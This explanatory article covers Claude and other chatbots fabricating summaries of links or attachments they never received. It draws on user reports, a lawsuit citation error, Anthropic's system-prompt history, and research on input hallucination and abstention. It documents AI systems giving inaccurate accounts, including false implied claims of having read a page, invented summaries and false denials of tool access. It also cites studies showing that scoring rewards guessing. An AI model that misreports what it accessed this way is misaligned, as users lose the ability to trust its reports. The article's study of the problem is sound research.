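# When Claude describes web pages, links or files it could not access

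## What happens when Claude is given a link or a file

Claude is an AI model made by Anthropic. People use it in Anthropic's apps and in apps built by other developers. Users often paste a link to a news story, or mention an attached contract, and ask for a summary. Sometimes Claude replies with a fluent, specific summary of a page or file that never reached it. Anthropic counts this as a form of "input hallucination", its term for a model inventing or misstating what it received. How this can happen depends on what Claude can read and how text gets to it.

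Claude can read only what is in its context window. Anthropic's developer page *Context windows* defines this as all the text a model can refer to while it writes a reply, including the reply itself. The window holds the user's messages, Claude's earlier answers, documents, images and some text that users rarely see, but not the web or the user's hard drive. Claude also has general knowledge from its training, which is sometimes quite exact for famous texts but cannot include a story published last week. Anthropic's lesson for ordinary users, *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, says that everything Claude knows comes from either its training or the current context.

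Claude usually has enough room for the text of a web page or file. The larger current models can take up to a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which is about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to the lesson. A news article fits easily, but something has to load its text first.

### How a page or a file gets into the window

When a user pastes a link into a chat, the context window receives only the characters of the address. Some program has to request the page from the site's server and insert its text before Claude can read it. Browsers do this as soon as a person clicks, so it is easy to forget that a link and its page are different things. Willison (2023), in *ChatGPT couldn't access the internet*, described people pasting links into OpenAI's chatbot at a time when it could open none of them. Given a link to Microsoft's list of supported Intel processors, ChatGPT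 produced a list of processors, which made it look very much as if it had read the page.

Claude gets web pages through tools, which are programs that it can request but cannot run. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". Claude writes a tool call, a request in a fixed format that names the tool and supplies its inputs. For a web page, the main input is the address. Anthropic's or the developer's software carries out the request and adds a tool result to the context window, and Claude continues from there. The sample result in Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* contains the page's address, title, full text and time of retrieval. An average page is about 2,500 tokens. Claude's apps have fetched pasted links since May 2025, when Willison (2025) relayed the news from Alex Albert of Anthropic.

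When a user attaches a file, the app uploads it and software converts it into text or images that the model can take in. Some content is lost in the process. According to Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude*, Claude gets both the text and the pictures of a PDF of up to 100 pages, but only the text of a longer one. It also gets only the text of other document types, so it receives the paragraphs around a chart in a Word report but not the chart. The app rejects a PDF of more than 1,000 pages and shows the user an error message, but the conversation may contain no record of the file.

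Claude's context window already contains some text before the user types anything. This includes the system prompt, a set of instructions from a company or developer. Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps begin every conversation with one, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*. It can include information about what Claude is able to open. In March 2024, for example, Anthropic added a line, which Willison reproduced from Albert, telling Claude that it "cannot open URLs, links, or videos". The window also contains definitions of the available tools, so Claude often has some evidence about what it can access. Outsiders cannot always see that evidence, because Anthropic publishes only one version of the core prompt for each current model. That version is used in some chats with web search turned off, and Anthropic does not publish the versions for chats with search turned on.

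### Four ways to end up without the text

In the simplest case, Claude has no tool for opening links. In Claude's apps, that ability comes with web search, according to Anthropic's *Enable and use web search*. A user can switch web search off for a chat, and in a company account an owner has to enable it first. The newest version of the apps has no switch, and Claude searches when that seems useful. A developer's product has no fetching tool unless the developer adds one. Without the tool, Claude receives the address but not the page. No error message appears, because nothing tried to open the page, so Claude has to notice that it has no way to fetch the page and none of its text.

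Claude has more information when it uses a tool and the tool fails. If the site refuses the request or the link is dead, Anthropic's own fetching tool returns an error code instead of the page, such as one for an address it could not reach. Developers' tools can also mark a result as an error. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* gives an example in which a weather service is down and Claude tells the user that it could not get the weather, and why. But both the error mark and the result's content are optional, so a badly built tool can return an empty result with no sign that anything went wrong.

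It is harder to catch the problem when the tool works but returns only part of the page. *Key Findings for Claude’s Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*, by a tester who publishes as rhyannonjoy, describes a long tutorial for which the tool returned only the title, a preview notice and a menu placeholder. The rest needed JavaScript, code that assembles a page in the reader's browser, and the tool does not run JavaScript. Claude correctly pointed out what was missing. In a test with a 5,000-token limit, the text broke off in the middle of a navigation link, before the tutorial began.

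Such results are common on the web at large. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, fetched thousands of pages with a simple program and looked at those for which the server returned 200, the status code for success. About a fifth of these lacked the page's main content. The server had instead sent empty page frames, checks for bots, block notices, error pages or incomplete text. Zhang writes that an agent that reads most of these responses "has not read the page". Zhang used a custom program running from a single location, and the language model that labeled the pages flagged somewhat too many. The share for Claude's tool could therefore well be different, but it would face the same problem of requests that are reported as successful and return some text without the article.

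Last, the attachment may never arrive. The user writes "see attached" and attaches nothing, or the upload fails, or a developer's software loses the file. Claude's context window then mentions a file but doesn't contain it. People often forget attachments in email too, and the usual reply is a short note asking for the file. This case is a little harder for Claude than a missing tool because the user has just said, in good faith, that the file is there.

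### A worked example

The following link is an invention, and so are the newspaper and the town:

`larkmouthgazette.example/2026/03/12/council-rejects-tram-plan-after-protest`

Suppose a user pastes the link and asks for a summary, but nothing fetches the page. The address still contains a lot of information. The publication is the *Larkmouth Gazette*, presumably a local paper, and the date is Thursday, 12 March 2026. According to the six headline words, a council rejected a tram plan after a protest. It is also general knowledge that councils decide such things by vote, and that people who oppose tram lines tend to complain about the cost, the roadworks and the loss of parking. Any competent writer could use all this to write four believable paragraphs.

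However, the address lacks the details that would make a summary useful. Claude would have to make up the vote count, the tram's price and route, the councillors' names, every quotation, and who protested and on which side. The word "after" leaves open whether the protest swayed the council or merely came earlier. The address also isn't evidence that the article exists, because anyone can type one.

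Years before Claude appeared, researchers had seen a language model make up a page's contents from its address. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a model on web documents that each began with the document's address, and then gave it addresses of pages that didn't exist. An address with CNN's name, a date and the words "us president meets british pm" produced a news story. The president was Bush when the address was dated 2007, Obama for 2014 and Trump for 2018. The words "star spotted" produced a story about astronomy under CNN's address, and one about a sighting of the actress Winona Ryder under an entertainment site's address. The 2007 story had the right president but the wrong prime minister. It was dated September and had Bush meeting Tony Blair in Downing Street, although Blair had left office in June.

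Knowing an article's publication, date and headline helps a model predict its wording, but most of the uncertainty remains. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) tested how well Grover, a model that writes whole news articles from such details, predicted the text of real ones. It measured this by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for each next word. Supplying the publication, date, authors and headline lowered perplexity by between 0.6 and 0.9, and for the largest version of Grover it was still 8.7. A model that writes the article anyway fills the gap with what such articles usually contain.

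A model can also summarize a page that doesn't exist if the address looks plausible. Willison made up four links to stories about the singer Taylor Swift on the technology site Ars Technica. ChatGPT declined to summarize two that involved pandas, calling them fictional. It also declined one about science education dated March 2023, saying the date was still in the future. When Willison changed the year to 2021, ChatGPT invented a summary that included a tweet and a teachers' conference.

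An accurate reply to the Larkmouth request depends on what went wrong. The last row of the table is for a case where the user had saved the article as a PDF and meant to attach it. The link and the replies are invented.

| Situation | What Claude has | An accurate reply |
|---|---|---|
| No tool exists | The address | "I can't open links in this chat, so I haven't read this. The address suggests a *Larkmouth Gazette* story from 12 March 2026 about a council rejecting a tram plan. If you paste the text, I'll summarize it." |
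| The tool fails | The address and an error | "I tried to open the article, but the request failed and I got none of the text. You could paste it here, or I can try again." |
| The tool returns part of the page | The headline and two paragraphs | "I got only the opening of the article. It reports a 9–6 vote against the plan. The text stops before any reasons, so I can't tell you why." |
| The attachment never arrives | The user's message | "I don't see a PDF in our conversation. Could you attach it again?" |

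Claude can truthfully say "I tried to open the article" if a tool failed, but not if it had no tool to try. Admitting that it could not read something can also mislead. Willison once gave ChatGPT a link to a Google document that anyone with the link could view. ChatGPT correctly replied that it could not access the document, but it asked for the text or a "publicly accessible link", and such a link would not have helped.

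### Content claims and access claims

An invented summary usually contains two kinds of claim. A content claim is about what a page or file says, such as "the article argues that the tram would cost too much". An access claim states or implies that Claude opened or read the page or file, such as "I have read the article". Checking a content claim requires looking at the page or file itself, whereas the conversation record shows whether the text was ever in the context window, which is what an access claim depends on.

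Claude's claim to have read a page can be false even when its description of the page is true. Suppose Claude, with no tool available, replies: "I've read the article. Larkmouth's council voted down the tram plan after residents protested about the cost." Most of this comes from the link's address, and the residents and the cost are plausible guesses. If the real article reports exactly that, the content claim is true but the access claim is still false. A user who compares the summary with the page will find no mistakes, and will probably be less careful with the next summary. Claude can also receive the full article and confuse the two sides of a 9–6 vote, in which case it has read the page but describes it wrongly.

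Claims of access are usually implied, and few are as explicit as "I have read the article". When a user has asked for a summary, a reply that begins "The article reports" implies that Claude has read the article. "Going by the address, the article probably reports" offers the same guess without that implication and lets the user decide how much to rely on it.

Claude can also have access to only part of a document, or lose access later. If it has seen only two paragraphs of an article, saying "I read the article" is misleading, even if everything it says about those paragraphs is right. In a long conversation, the app may replace earlier messages with a summary written by Claude to free up room in the context window. According to Anthropic's lesson, this may drop details. Claude could then truthfully say that it read the user's contract an hour ago, but have only its own summary to quote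 from.

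## User reports and company statements from before Claude could open links

Claude's apps could not open web pages until the spring of 2025. The evidence on what Claude did with links before then comes from blog posts, forum complaints, a court filing and Anthropic's instructions to the model. The most careful early experiments tested OpenAI's ChatGPT. They show how descriptions of unopened pages looked to users and why the problem was hard to catch, but not how often Claude did the same thing.

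### ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024

In March 2023, Willison tried made-up Taylor Swift links in ChatGPT, which rejected the first two and invented a summary for a more believable one. ChatGPT was reacting only to the words and dates in the addresses, but the refusals were almost as misleading as the invented summary because they made it appear to be checking the pages. Willison had used ChatGPT since its launch, but briefly wondered whether OpenAI had added web access after all and "still nearly fell for this".

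GPT-4, which OpenAI released that same month, did a little better. When Willison asked it for Microsoft's list of supported processors, it replied that it could not access websites. But when he gave it the believable Swift link, it described an opinion piece that Swift had supposedly written for Ars Technica. The older model, given essentially the same link, had described a report about a tweet. No such article existed. Willison could find no pattern in when GPT-4 refused and when it invented a summary, so one honest refusal gave users no good reason to trust the next summary.

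Willison suggested that doubters add some words to the address of a link the chatbot has apparently read, make sure that no page exists at the new address, and ask for a summary again. If the chatbot provides one, it can evidently write a summary without a page to read. This does not quite prove that the first summary was also invented, but it removes the main reason for believing that summary.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot handled the same Swift link much better. It could read stored copies of pages from Bing's search index, but it had none for this address. It searched for the words in the link, replied that the article was not available, and offered some facts about Swift and education from other sources. Like ChatGPT, it did not have the article, but a reader could tell where its answer came from.

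By May 2024 ChatGPT could browse the web, but it still invented a summary when a site denied it access. Nilay Patel, editor of the technology site The Verge, pasted in a link to one of his own articles, and the reply was entirely made up, according to *Nilay Patel reports a hallucinated ChatGPT summary of his own article* (Willison, 2024). Patel knew what the article said, so he was unusually well placed to notice. The Verge had disallowed ChatGPT's browsing program in its robots.txt, a file in which a site lists the automated programs it does not want.

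The Patel case shows that giving a chatbot a browser is not enough to end the problem. Willison's account does not include what the browsing program sent back to the model after the block, so it is unclear which part of the system was at fault. If the model received a clear error, it failed to act on it, but if it received nothing, OpenAI's software was partly at fault.

### Early reports about Claude

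Reports about Claude from these years are fewer and less detailed. One of the earliest is Everyday AI's *AI Chatbots are lying about the internet*, a newsletter that tried five chatbots on links. It is undated but presents Google's robot model RT-2 as news, which puts it in late July 2023. It reports that Claude 2 "now tells you it can't read links". The rest of the sentence is garbled but seems to mean that Claude used to make things up. The newsletter prints no transcripts, so its account is closer to a recollection than a test. If it is right, Claude was already turning down some links more than seven months before Anthropic added an instruction to do so.

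Durner, in *Anthropic's Claude 2*, tried files instead. A 1,027-page book failed to load, and the app displayed the message "Text extraction failed", so the user knew about the problem before asking Claude anything. A 62-page legislative document loaded properly, but Durner found that Claude's answers about documents also drew on outside knowledge. One answer included a web address that was not in the document, and Claude admitted this when asked. Outside material in an answer is therefore weak evidence that Claude never received the file.

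A user of Make, a service for automating office tasks, posted *Eden now cant access external URLS?* on its forum. The user had been sending article links to an Anthropic model through another company, Eden AI, and getting summaries back. This was "working fine", the user wrote, until the model apologized and replied that it could not access external links. The user had changed nothing and wanted to know what had broken. The earlier summaries may have been guesses from the addresses, in which case nothing had broken and an honest reply looked like a fault. But Eden AI may also have fetched the pages at first and then stopped. The undated post does not show which happened, and the user does not mention comparing any of the summaries with the articles.

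Forum users also complained about Claude and research papers. One recalled that Claude had claimed to have gone away and read a paper, which it could not do. The user chose not to share the conversation.

The best-documented case comes from a lawsuit in which music publishers sued Anthropic over its use of song lyrics in training. In April 2025, Olivia Chen, an Anthropic data scientist, submitted an expert report, and the publishers claimed that one of the articles it cited did not exist. Dukanovic (2025), in *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365*, explained the mistake under penalty of perjury. Dukanovic, a lawyer for Anthropic, had given Claude.ai a link to a real article in *The American Statistician* and asked for a properly formatted citation. Claude returned the right journal and year but the wrong title and authors.

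One would expect these errors if Claude had only the address, because a journal's links often identify the journal and the year but not the title or the authors. However, Dukanovic does not say whether web search was on, and by April paying users could switch it on. The same round of formatting introduced small wording errors into two other citations, such as an extra word in a company's name, so some of the mistakes may be unrelated to whether Claude could open the page.

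When the lawyers reviewed the citation, they clicked the link, read the article and confirmed that it supported Chen's point, but they did not notice that the citation gave a different title and different authors. Fortune (2025) noted that the citation had the correct volume and page numbers, but according to Dukanovic, the legal team had corrected those.

### What Anthropic acknowledged

Anthropic warned in an undated article on its public help pages, online by March 2025, that Claude "can sometimes hallucinate its capabilities" in trying to be helpful. The company said that Claude had no access to the internet, email or other software, "even if it claims otherwise". The article covers false claims of access but does not mention invented summaries, although a user who believes that Claude can open links will probably believe its summaries of them too.

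Alex Albert was more specific in a statement that Willison reproduced. He said Anthropic added the system prompt line of mid-March 2024 "to prevent Claude from thinking it can open URLs". The line stated that Claude could not open them and instructed it, if a user seemed to expect otherwise, to clear up the misunderstanding and ask the user to paste in the text.

The Decoder's *Why Anthropic's Claude 3 seems more human than other chatbots* reproduces the full prompt dated 4 March 2024, as posted by Amanda Askell of Anthropic. That prompt was only about 200 words long and did not mention links. Anthropic added the line about links within about two weeks, having decided that Claude's mistaken belief was worth addressing in such a short prompt.

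### What happened to the instruction

Anthropic began publishing its system prompts in August 2024, as Willison (2024), in *Anthropic Release Notes*, reported at the time. Anthropic's archive makes it possible to follow the line from July 2024 onward. Together with the two earlier texts, it gives this history:

| Date of prompt | Model | Instruction about links |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2024 | Claude 3 | None |
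| Mid-March 2024 | Claude 3 | Claude cannot open links and should ask for the text |
| 12 July 2024 | Claude Opus 3, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | The same, slightly reworded for Sonnet |
| 12 July 2024 | Claude Haiku 3 | None |
| 9 September to 22 November 2024 | Claude Sonnet 3.5 (three versions) | The same |
| 22 October 2024 | Claude Haiku 3.5, text-only version | The same |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | None |
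| 22 May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | None |
| 16 April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | None about links, but Claude must look for a suitable tool before it denies having access |

Anthropic never applied the line to every model. Haiku 3, the smallest Claude 3 model, did not have it in July 2024. Haiku 3.5's second prompt, for chats with images, also lacks it. The archive lists that prompt under October 2024, but the prompt mentions Sonnet 3.7, so Anthropic must have revised it in 2025.

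The line disappeared with Sonnet 3.7, about three and a half weeks before Anthropic announced web search on 20 March in *Claude can now search the web* (2025). According to Willison (2025), in *Claude can now search the web*, the feature was at first a setting for paying users of Sonnet 3.7. Claude did not begin to fetch any link that a user pasted until May. In the weeks before 20 March, Sonnet 3.7 therefore had neither a tool for reading web pages nor a published instruction saying that it lacked one. The closest remaining instruction in its prompt covered questions about papers, books or articles on niche topics. Claude was to avoid citing particular works and to explain that it lacked "access to search or a database".

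Anthropic has not explained why it removed the line. The obvious explanation is that it was preparing for web search, which would soon make the line false for many users. The newer model may also no longer have needed it. Breunig (2025) argues that Anthropic uses system prompts for quick repairs and drops each one when training has fixed the behavior. Breunig's examples come from the next model change, from Claude 3.7 to Claude 4, when instructions about counting letters disappeared and the new model counted correctly without them.

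But Anthropic has also dropped instructions when the problem they addressed seemed to remain. The old prompt had tried to stop Claude from giving the standard answer to altered riddles. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) tested Sonnet 4 on one of these riddles, and it got the answer wrong both with and without the old instruction. The removal of the line about links is therefore poor evidence that Claude had stopped inventing pages.

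The archive is also incomplete because it omits the descriptions of Claude's tools. Willison had to use a leaked copy to read those for Claude 4. The search instructions alone were 6,471 tokens long and stated near the start that Claude has access to a web search tool. By May 2025, much of Claude's information about web access came from text that Anthropic did not publish.

### When Claude denied access that it had

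Some users encountered the opposite error, in which Claude denied having access that it had. A customer of another company's assistant, which gave Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet a web research tool, complained that Claude occasionally refused to visit a link, saying it had no internet access. Sometimes Claude said it could not use the tool while using it. Reminding Claude that it had the tool was enough to get it to try again.

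A fixed instruction can cause this error by becoming outdated. "Claude cannot open URLs" is true in an app with no fetching tool. If the company later adds one and forgets to remove the line, the context window will contain both the tool and the outdated instruction. A model that follows the instruction will wrongly tell users that it can't open pages, and they will have no reason to doubt it.

Anthropic's own line is unlikely to have caused that customer's trouble, though, because Anthropic adds its system prompts only in its own apps. The other company may have written a similar line, or Claude may have learned in training to deny having web access. A habit learned in training has the same weakness as a fixed line, because it forms before anyone knows which tools a product will supply. The same reasoning applies to the Eden AI user, whose model apologized for being unable to open links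 even though it was running without Anthropic's prompt.

The 2026 prompt for Opus 4.7 replaces the fixed statement with a rule that Claude may deny having access to something only after a search has found no suitable tool. Claude runs this search with a tool called tool_search, because some of its tools are not loaded at the start of a conversation. Willison has compared system prompts to warning signs, which hint that somebody once did what they forbid. On that reading, Anthropic had seen too many false denials by 2026, though it gives no reason for the rule in the prompt.

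The same prompt still includes instructions to prevent the original failure. It gives a missing attachment as an example of when Claude must ask the user before answering. It also says that a user may mention an image but forget to upload it, so Claude "has to check for itself". Both rules direct Claude to what is in the conversation, and they stay correct when the product changes.

### Whether the 2024 instruction worked

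Anthropic may have measured the effect of the 2024 line, but it has published no results. In December 2024, Willison (2024) quoted Askell's advice on developing a system prompt, which was to start with a set of messages on which the model fails, find an instruction that fixes those failures, and then look for messages to which the model wrongly applies the instruction. For the line about links, a good example of such a message would be one that contains an article's full text along with its address. If Anthropic worked this way in March 2024, it had at least a small comparison of Claude with and without the line.

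User reports cannot show how often Claude invented summaries, because nobody knows how many ordinary requests went unreported. People tend to post when an invented summary has embarrassed or amused them. They do not post about the ones they believed, and errors are easy to miss. Dukanovic's colleagues overlooked a wrong title with the article open in front of them. Comparing complaints from before and after March 2024 would not reliably show whether the instruction helped, because new models could also explain any change. Claude 3 was then less than two weeks old, and Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet that June. Albert's statement establishes that the failure occurred in Claude and that Anthropic took it seriously enough to act. Measuring the rate would require a test in which someone deliberately removes the page or file and counts how often Claude describes it anyway.

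## Why a model writes about a page it never received

The simplest explanation for invented summaries begins with pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model like Claude learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of documents. Many of these documents discuss other documents that they don't contain. A forum thread may open with a link and continue with comments from people who clicked it. The thread doesn't include the page, so a model that learns to predict the comments learns to make confident statements about a page from little more than its address. Office emails similarly discuss attached reports that are stored in separate files.

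This account of where the habit comes from is inferred from what such text looks like, but the habit itself is easy to demonstrate. Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format, and it continued with "Pickleball". Such sentences nearly always end with the name of a sport, and the model had no information about which one.

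### What the surrounding words give away

A link's address narrows the model's guess about the page, as the experiments with invented CNN links showed. Researchers have studied such cues more closely with pictures, which are easy to remove from a question. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) use "mirage" to mean a confident description of an image the model never received. They trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, with every X-ray removed. On new questions from the same collection, it beat much larger models that could see the images, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The questions evidently gave away many of the answers. Naming the collection a question came from also raised models' scores, and a newspaper's name in a link could help in the same way.

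Asadi and colleagues also gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 questions without their images, once without mentioning that the images were missing and once pointing this out and asking for its best guess. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three sets of questions when told to guess. The researchers infer that a model proceeding as if it had an image draws on patterns it doesn't use when it knowingly guesses. That is possible, but the comparison covers one model, and an instruction to guess could lower scores for other reasons.

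*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical version of the prediction account. Vision-language models take in both images and text, and their training rewards them for giving a high probability to the right answer. The paper proves that the best model that ignores images falls short of the best model that uses them by exactly I(A; V | Q), the information that the image V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known. If nine in ten questions of some type have the answer "yes", the shortfall is at most 0.47 bits per question, compared with up to 1 bit when "yes" and "no" are equally common. Training on predictable questions therefore gives a model little reward for using the image.

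This half of the argument doesn't apply well to web pages. A good summary of the Larkmouth article depends on details that aren't in its URL. A model that ignored articles would do badly at summarizing them, so training should teach it to read the ones it gets.

The other half applies better. If the training examples always include the right image, they never show the model what to do without it. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model then fills the gap with the images that usually accompany such a question:

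p(answer | question, no image) = sum over images v of p(answer | question, v) × p(v | question)

The formula gives the most weight to the most likely images, so the reply reads like an answer about a typical one. If we replace "image" with "article", the formula describes an invented summary of the Larkmouth story, which would resemble a typical report of a council rejecting a tram. The researchers assume, but do not prove, that a model fills in missing input this way.

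They did test the remedy that this explanation suggests. They trained models on each question four times, once with the right image and three times with a blank or wrong one, for which the correct reply was to decline. Across 15 training runs on 10 models, the models invented answers for 45% to 88% of blank or wrong images before the training and 3% to 18% after it. They stopped inventing answers for blank images entirely. General training in refusing questions did not have this effect. The models did become too cautious, and in its worst run one model declined a quarter of the questions that came with the right image. These results don't prove the explanation, but they are what one would expect if models invent images because training never covered the case.

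### When a wrong guess costs nothing

After pretraining, developers train and test models on scored tasks. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual scoring leads models to keep guessing, as students do on an exam where blank and wrong answers both earn nothing.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than "I don't know" whenever p is above zero. The researchers asked one model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A random date is right about once in 365 tries, so under this scoring even a random guess earns more on average than "I don't know".

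A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Let t be the level of confidence above which an answer is welcome, and let a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points. Answering then earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is exactly 0 when p equals t. Below that level, "I don't know" is the better choice. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3:

| Chance of being right | Average score, no penalty | Average score, penalty of 3 |
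|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | −2.80 |

(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would make guessing worthwhile from a confidence of two-thirds.)

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". They add that access to a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because the same scoring rewards a guess whenever the search doesn't settle the question.

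A guessed birthday will occasionally be right, but a summary of an unread page contains a dozen or more details, and the chance that they are all right is close to zero. A strict grader who had the article would fail almost every invented summary, so scoring by such graders would rarely reward a model for writing one.

But the grader may not have the article. Developers also use people or other models to judge which replies seem most helpful, and these judges may see only the request and the reply. Suppose, for illustration, that such a judge approves of a fluent invented summary 70% of the time and of "I can't open this link" 40% of the time. Inventing a summary then scores better on average, even though the summary is almost certainly wrong, because the score depends on convincing the judge. This step is an inference, since Kalai and colleagues leave out errors that a grader could recognize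 only with information outside the prompt and the reply, and they do not test summaries of missing pages.

WildBench, the exception among the ten benchmarks, has a language model grade open-ended answers on a scale. The researchers note that its instructions may lead the grader to rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains made-up details. When a question is about an article missing from the conversation, though, a grader could often avoid this mistake without having the article. It would only need to check whether the article's text appears in the conversation and, if it doesn't, mark down any reply that implies having read it.

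### Familiar names and the default refusal

Claude often declines to guess in its chat format. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in a chat which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologized and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure by that name. In 2025 they published an account of how the model arrives at such a reply. They broke its internal activity into "features", patterns that tend to appear with a particular concept, and graphed which features strengthened or weakened others as the model produced the first word of its answer.

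For the Batkin question, features related to sports pushed the model toward naming a sport, but a group that the researchers labeled "can't answer" had the stronger effect, and the model apologized. The chat format itself appeared to activate the "can't answer" features. This suggests that the model declines by default in a chat and can answer only when something suppresses that default. When the researchers asked about Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppressed it, and the model replied "Basketball".

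The researchers checked the graph by changing the features' activity directly. When they strengthened the known-answer features during the Batkin question, the model named seemingly random sports, including chess. When they weakened those features during the Jordan question, it sometimes answered with words of doubt such as "Hypothetical".

This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the answer is not. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognized his name. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when asked for a paper by the less famous Josh Batson.

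These experiments cover unfamiliar names and half-familiar topics, and none of the prompts referred to a missing page or file. The same explanation might apply to those cases. A link to a famous newspaper could seem as familiar to Claude as Karpathy's name and suppress the refusal, even though Claude doesn't have the article's text. If so, Claude should invent summaries more often for well-known publications than for unfamiliar ones like the *Larkmouth Gazette*. That would be easy to test by sending both kinds of link to a Claude model with no fetching tool.

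Even for names, the researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Activating the features for unknown names did not make the model decline the Jordan question, and the researchers had to apply changes much stronger than the features' natural activity. Similar work on another language model still supports the general idea, because signals of familiarity in that model could make it refuse questions about well-known people or invent facts about unknown ones.

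### Looking for the missing image inside a model

Other researchers have asked more directly whether a model's internal activity shows that it is answering without the evidence. They use probes, simple classifiers trained to detect some fact from that activity. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, studied whether a model that has an image is using it. The reply alone doesn't reveal this, so they ran each question with and without its image. If both replies gave the same answer in very similar words, they labeled the reply with the image as mirage-like. If the model replied that it couldn't tell without the image, they labeled the reply with the image as non-mirage. They left out unclear cases.

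A probe might learn to recognize topics or writing styles instead. To reduce this risk, the researchers had another model reword each question four times. These small changes sometimes flipped a reply's label, which produced pairs of oppositely labeled replies to almost the same question about the same image. The researchers trained probes on these pairs for two openly available models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL-Instruct. For comparison, they trained a classifier only on the words of the replies.

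The table gives the share of replies that each method labeled correctly on three sets of questions. Random guessing would get about 50%.

| Model and method | Radiology (VQA-RAD) | College subjects (MMMU-Pro) | Expert medicine (MedXpertQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis, words only | 61.9% | 57.7% | 66.7% |
| Ovis, probe | 75.0% | 65.0% | 68.0% |
| Ovis, probe on the change between runs | 97.4% | 90.8% | 71.0% |
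| Qwen, words only | 59.1% | 54.8% | 45.5% |
| Qwen, probe | 72.0% | 57.8% | 57.2% |
| Qwen, probe on the change between runs | 96.0% | 79.4% | 76.2% |

The ordinary probes beat the word classifier everywhere, so the models' internal activity contains some information about whether they are using the image. But the signal is modest outside radiology, and the smallest gap, for Ovis on expert medicine, is based on only 18 training examples.

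The much higher figures come from probes that used the change in activity when the image was removed. The researchers had defined the labels by comparing the same two runs, so these probes may partly be detecting that the two replies were alike.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages come in two kinds. In one, the model answers from the wording of the question, and in the other, it internally forms something like a false image and answers as if that were real. Their main evidence is the radiology set. Compared with the bare prompt "What is the answer?", radiology questions on average lowered the probability Ovis gave to the right answer, while questions from the other two sets raised it. The wording of the radiology questions therefore helped little, yet the models often gave the same answer with and without the image.

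The researchers present the two kinds as a hypothesis because they did not alter the models' activity to see whether the replies would change. An invented summary based on the words in a link looks more like the first kind. The probes also concern images that the models did receive, so they are better evidence about ignoring an input than about lacking one.

*To See or To Please* (Hong and Quan, 2026) tests a case closer to a missing file. Hong and Quan replaced the images in 1,000 questions with plain black ones and trained probes to tell the black images from the originals in nine openly available models. In every model, the best probe was right at least 99% of the time. Yet how often the models invented an answer about a black image ranged from almost never to almost always. A model can therefore register internally that a picture is blank and still describe it.

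Hong and Quan stress that their experiment does not show that the models use this signal. A black picture is also easier to detect than a forgotten attachment, because it is still an input and leaves an unmistakable trace in the model's activity. When a PDF was never attached, the model has only the user's mention of it.

An earlier version of the paper counted many explicit refusals as inventions. In the corrected version, the share of cases in which a model registered the black image, was affected by it and still made something up is 28.1%, down from 75.9%. The same mistake may explain why an attempted fix failed. Hong and Quan had trained one model to prefer its replies to real images over its replies to black ones, using cases that the old rule had labeled as inventions. Afterward the model invented answers for 99.7% of black images, up from 45.8%. In the main test, about two-thirds of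 this model's replies with the old label had actually been refusals, so the scoring error may have led the training to punish honest replies and teach the model to make things up.

### Spotting the gap and answering anyway

Incomplete math problems are the nearest equivalent in plain text. In *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), Li and Gu use a problem that asks for the cost of a payphone call but leaves out the initial rate. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, often wrote that the rate was missing and then assumed one. When one such model, Qwen3-4B, wrote in its working that a fact was missing, it still invented an answer more than 40% of the time.

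*Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) found that in about 20% of the failures it examined, the model's working included the need to ask for information. This lower figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, because it is a share of failures and the earlier one is a share of recognized gaps. It does suggest that models often fail without ever writing that something is missing.

Li and Gu found that Qwen3-4B handled 47.0% of unanswerable questions correctly on its own, and 74.8% when a two-sentence instruction told it to abstain if the information was insufficient. They then used only the payphone problem to train the model to behave as though it had been given the instruction. After ten small updates it reached 86.1%, on questions that included history and graduate-level science. The gain vanished when they restored the missing rate and trained on the complete problem. So little training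 could hardly have taught the model to detect missing information from scratch. More likely it already had this ability but often failed to use it. The researchers attribute that failure to training that mostly rewards final answers.

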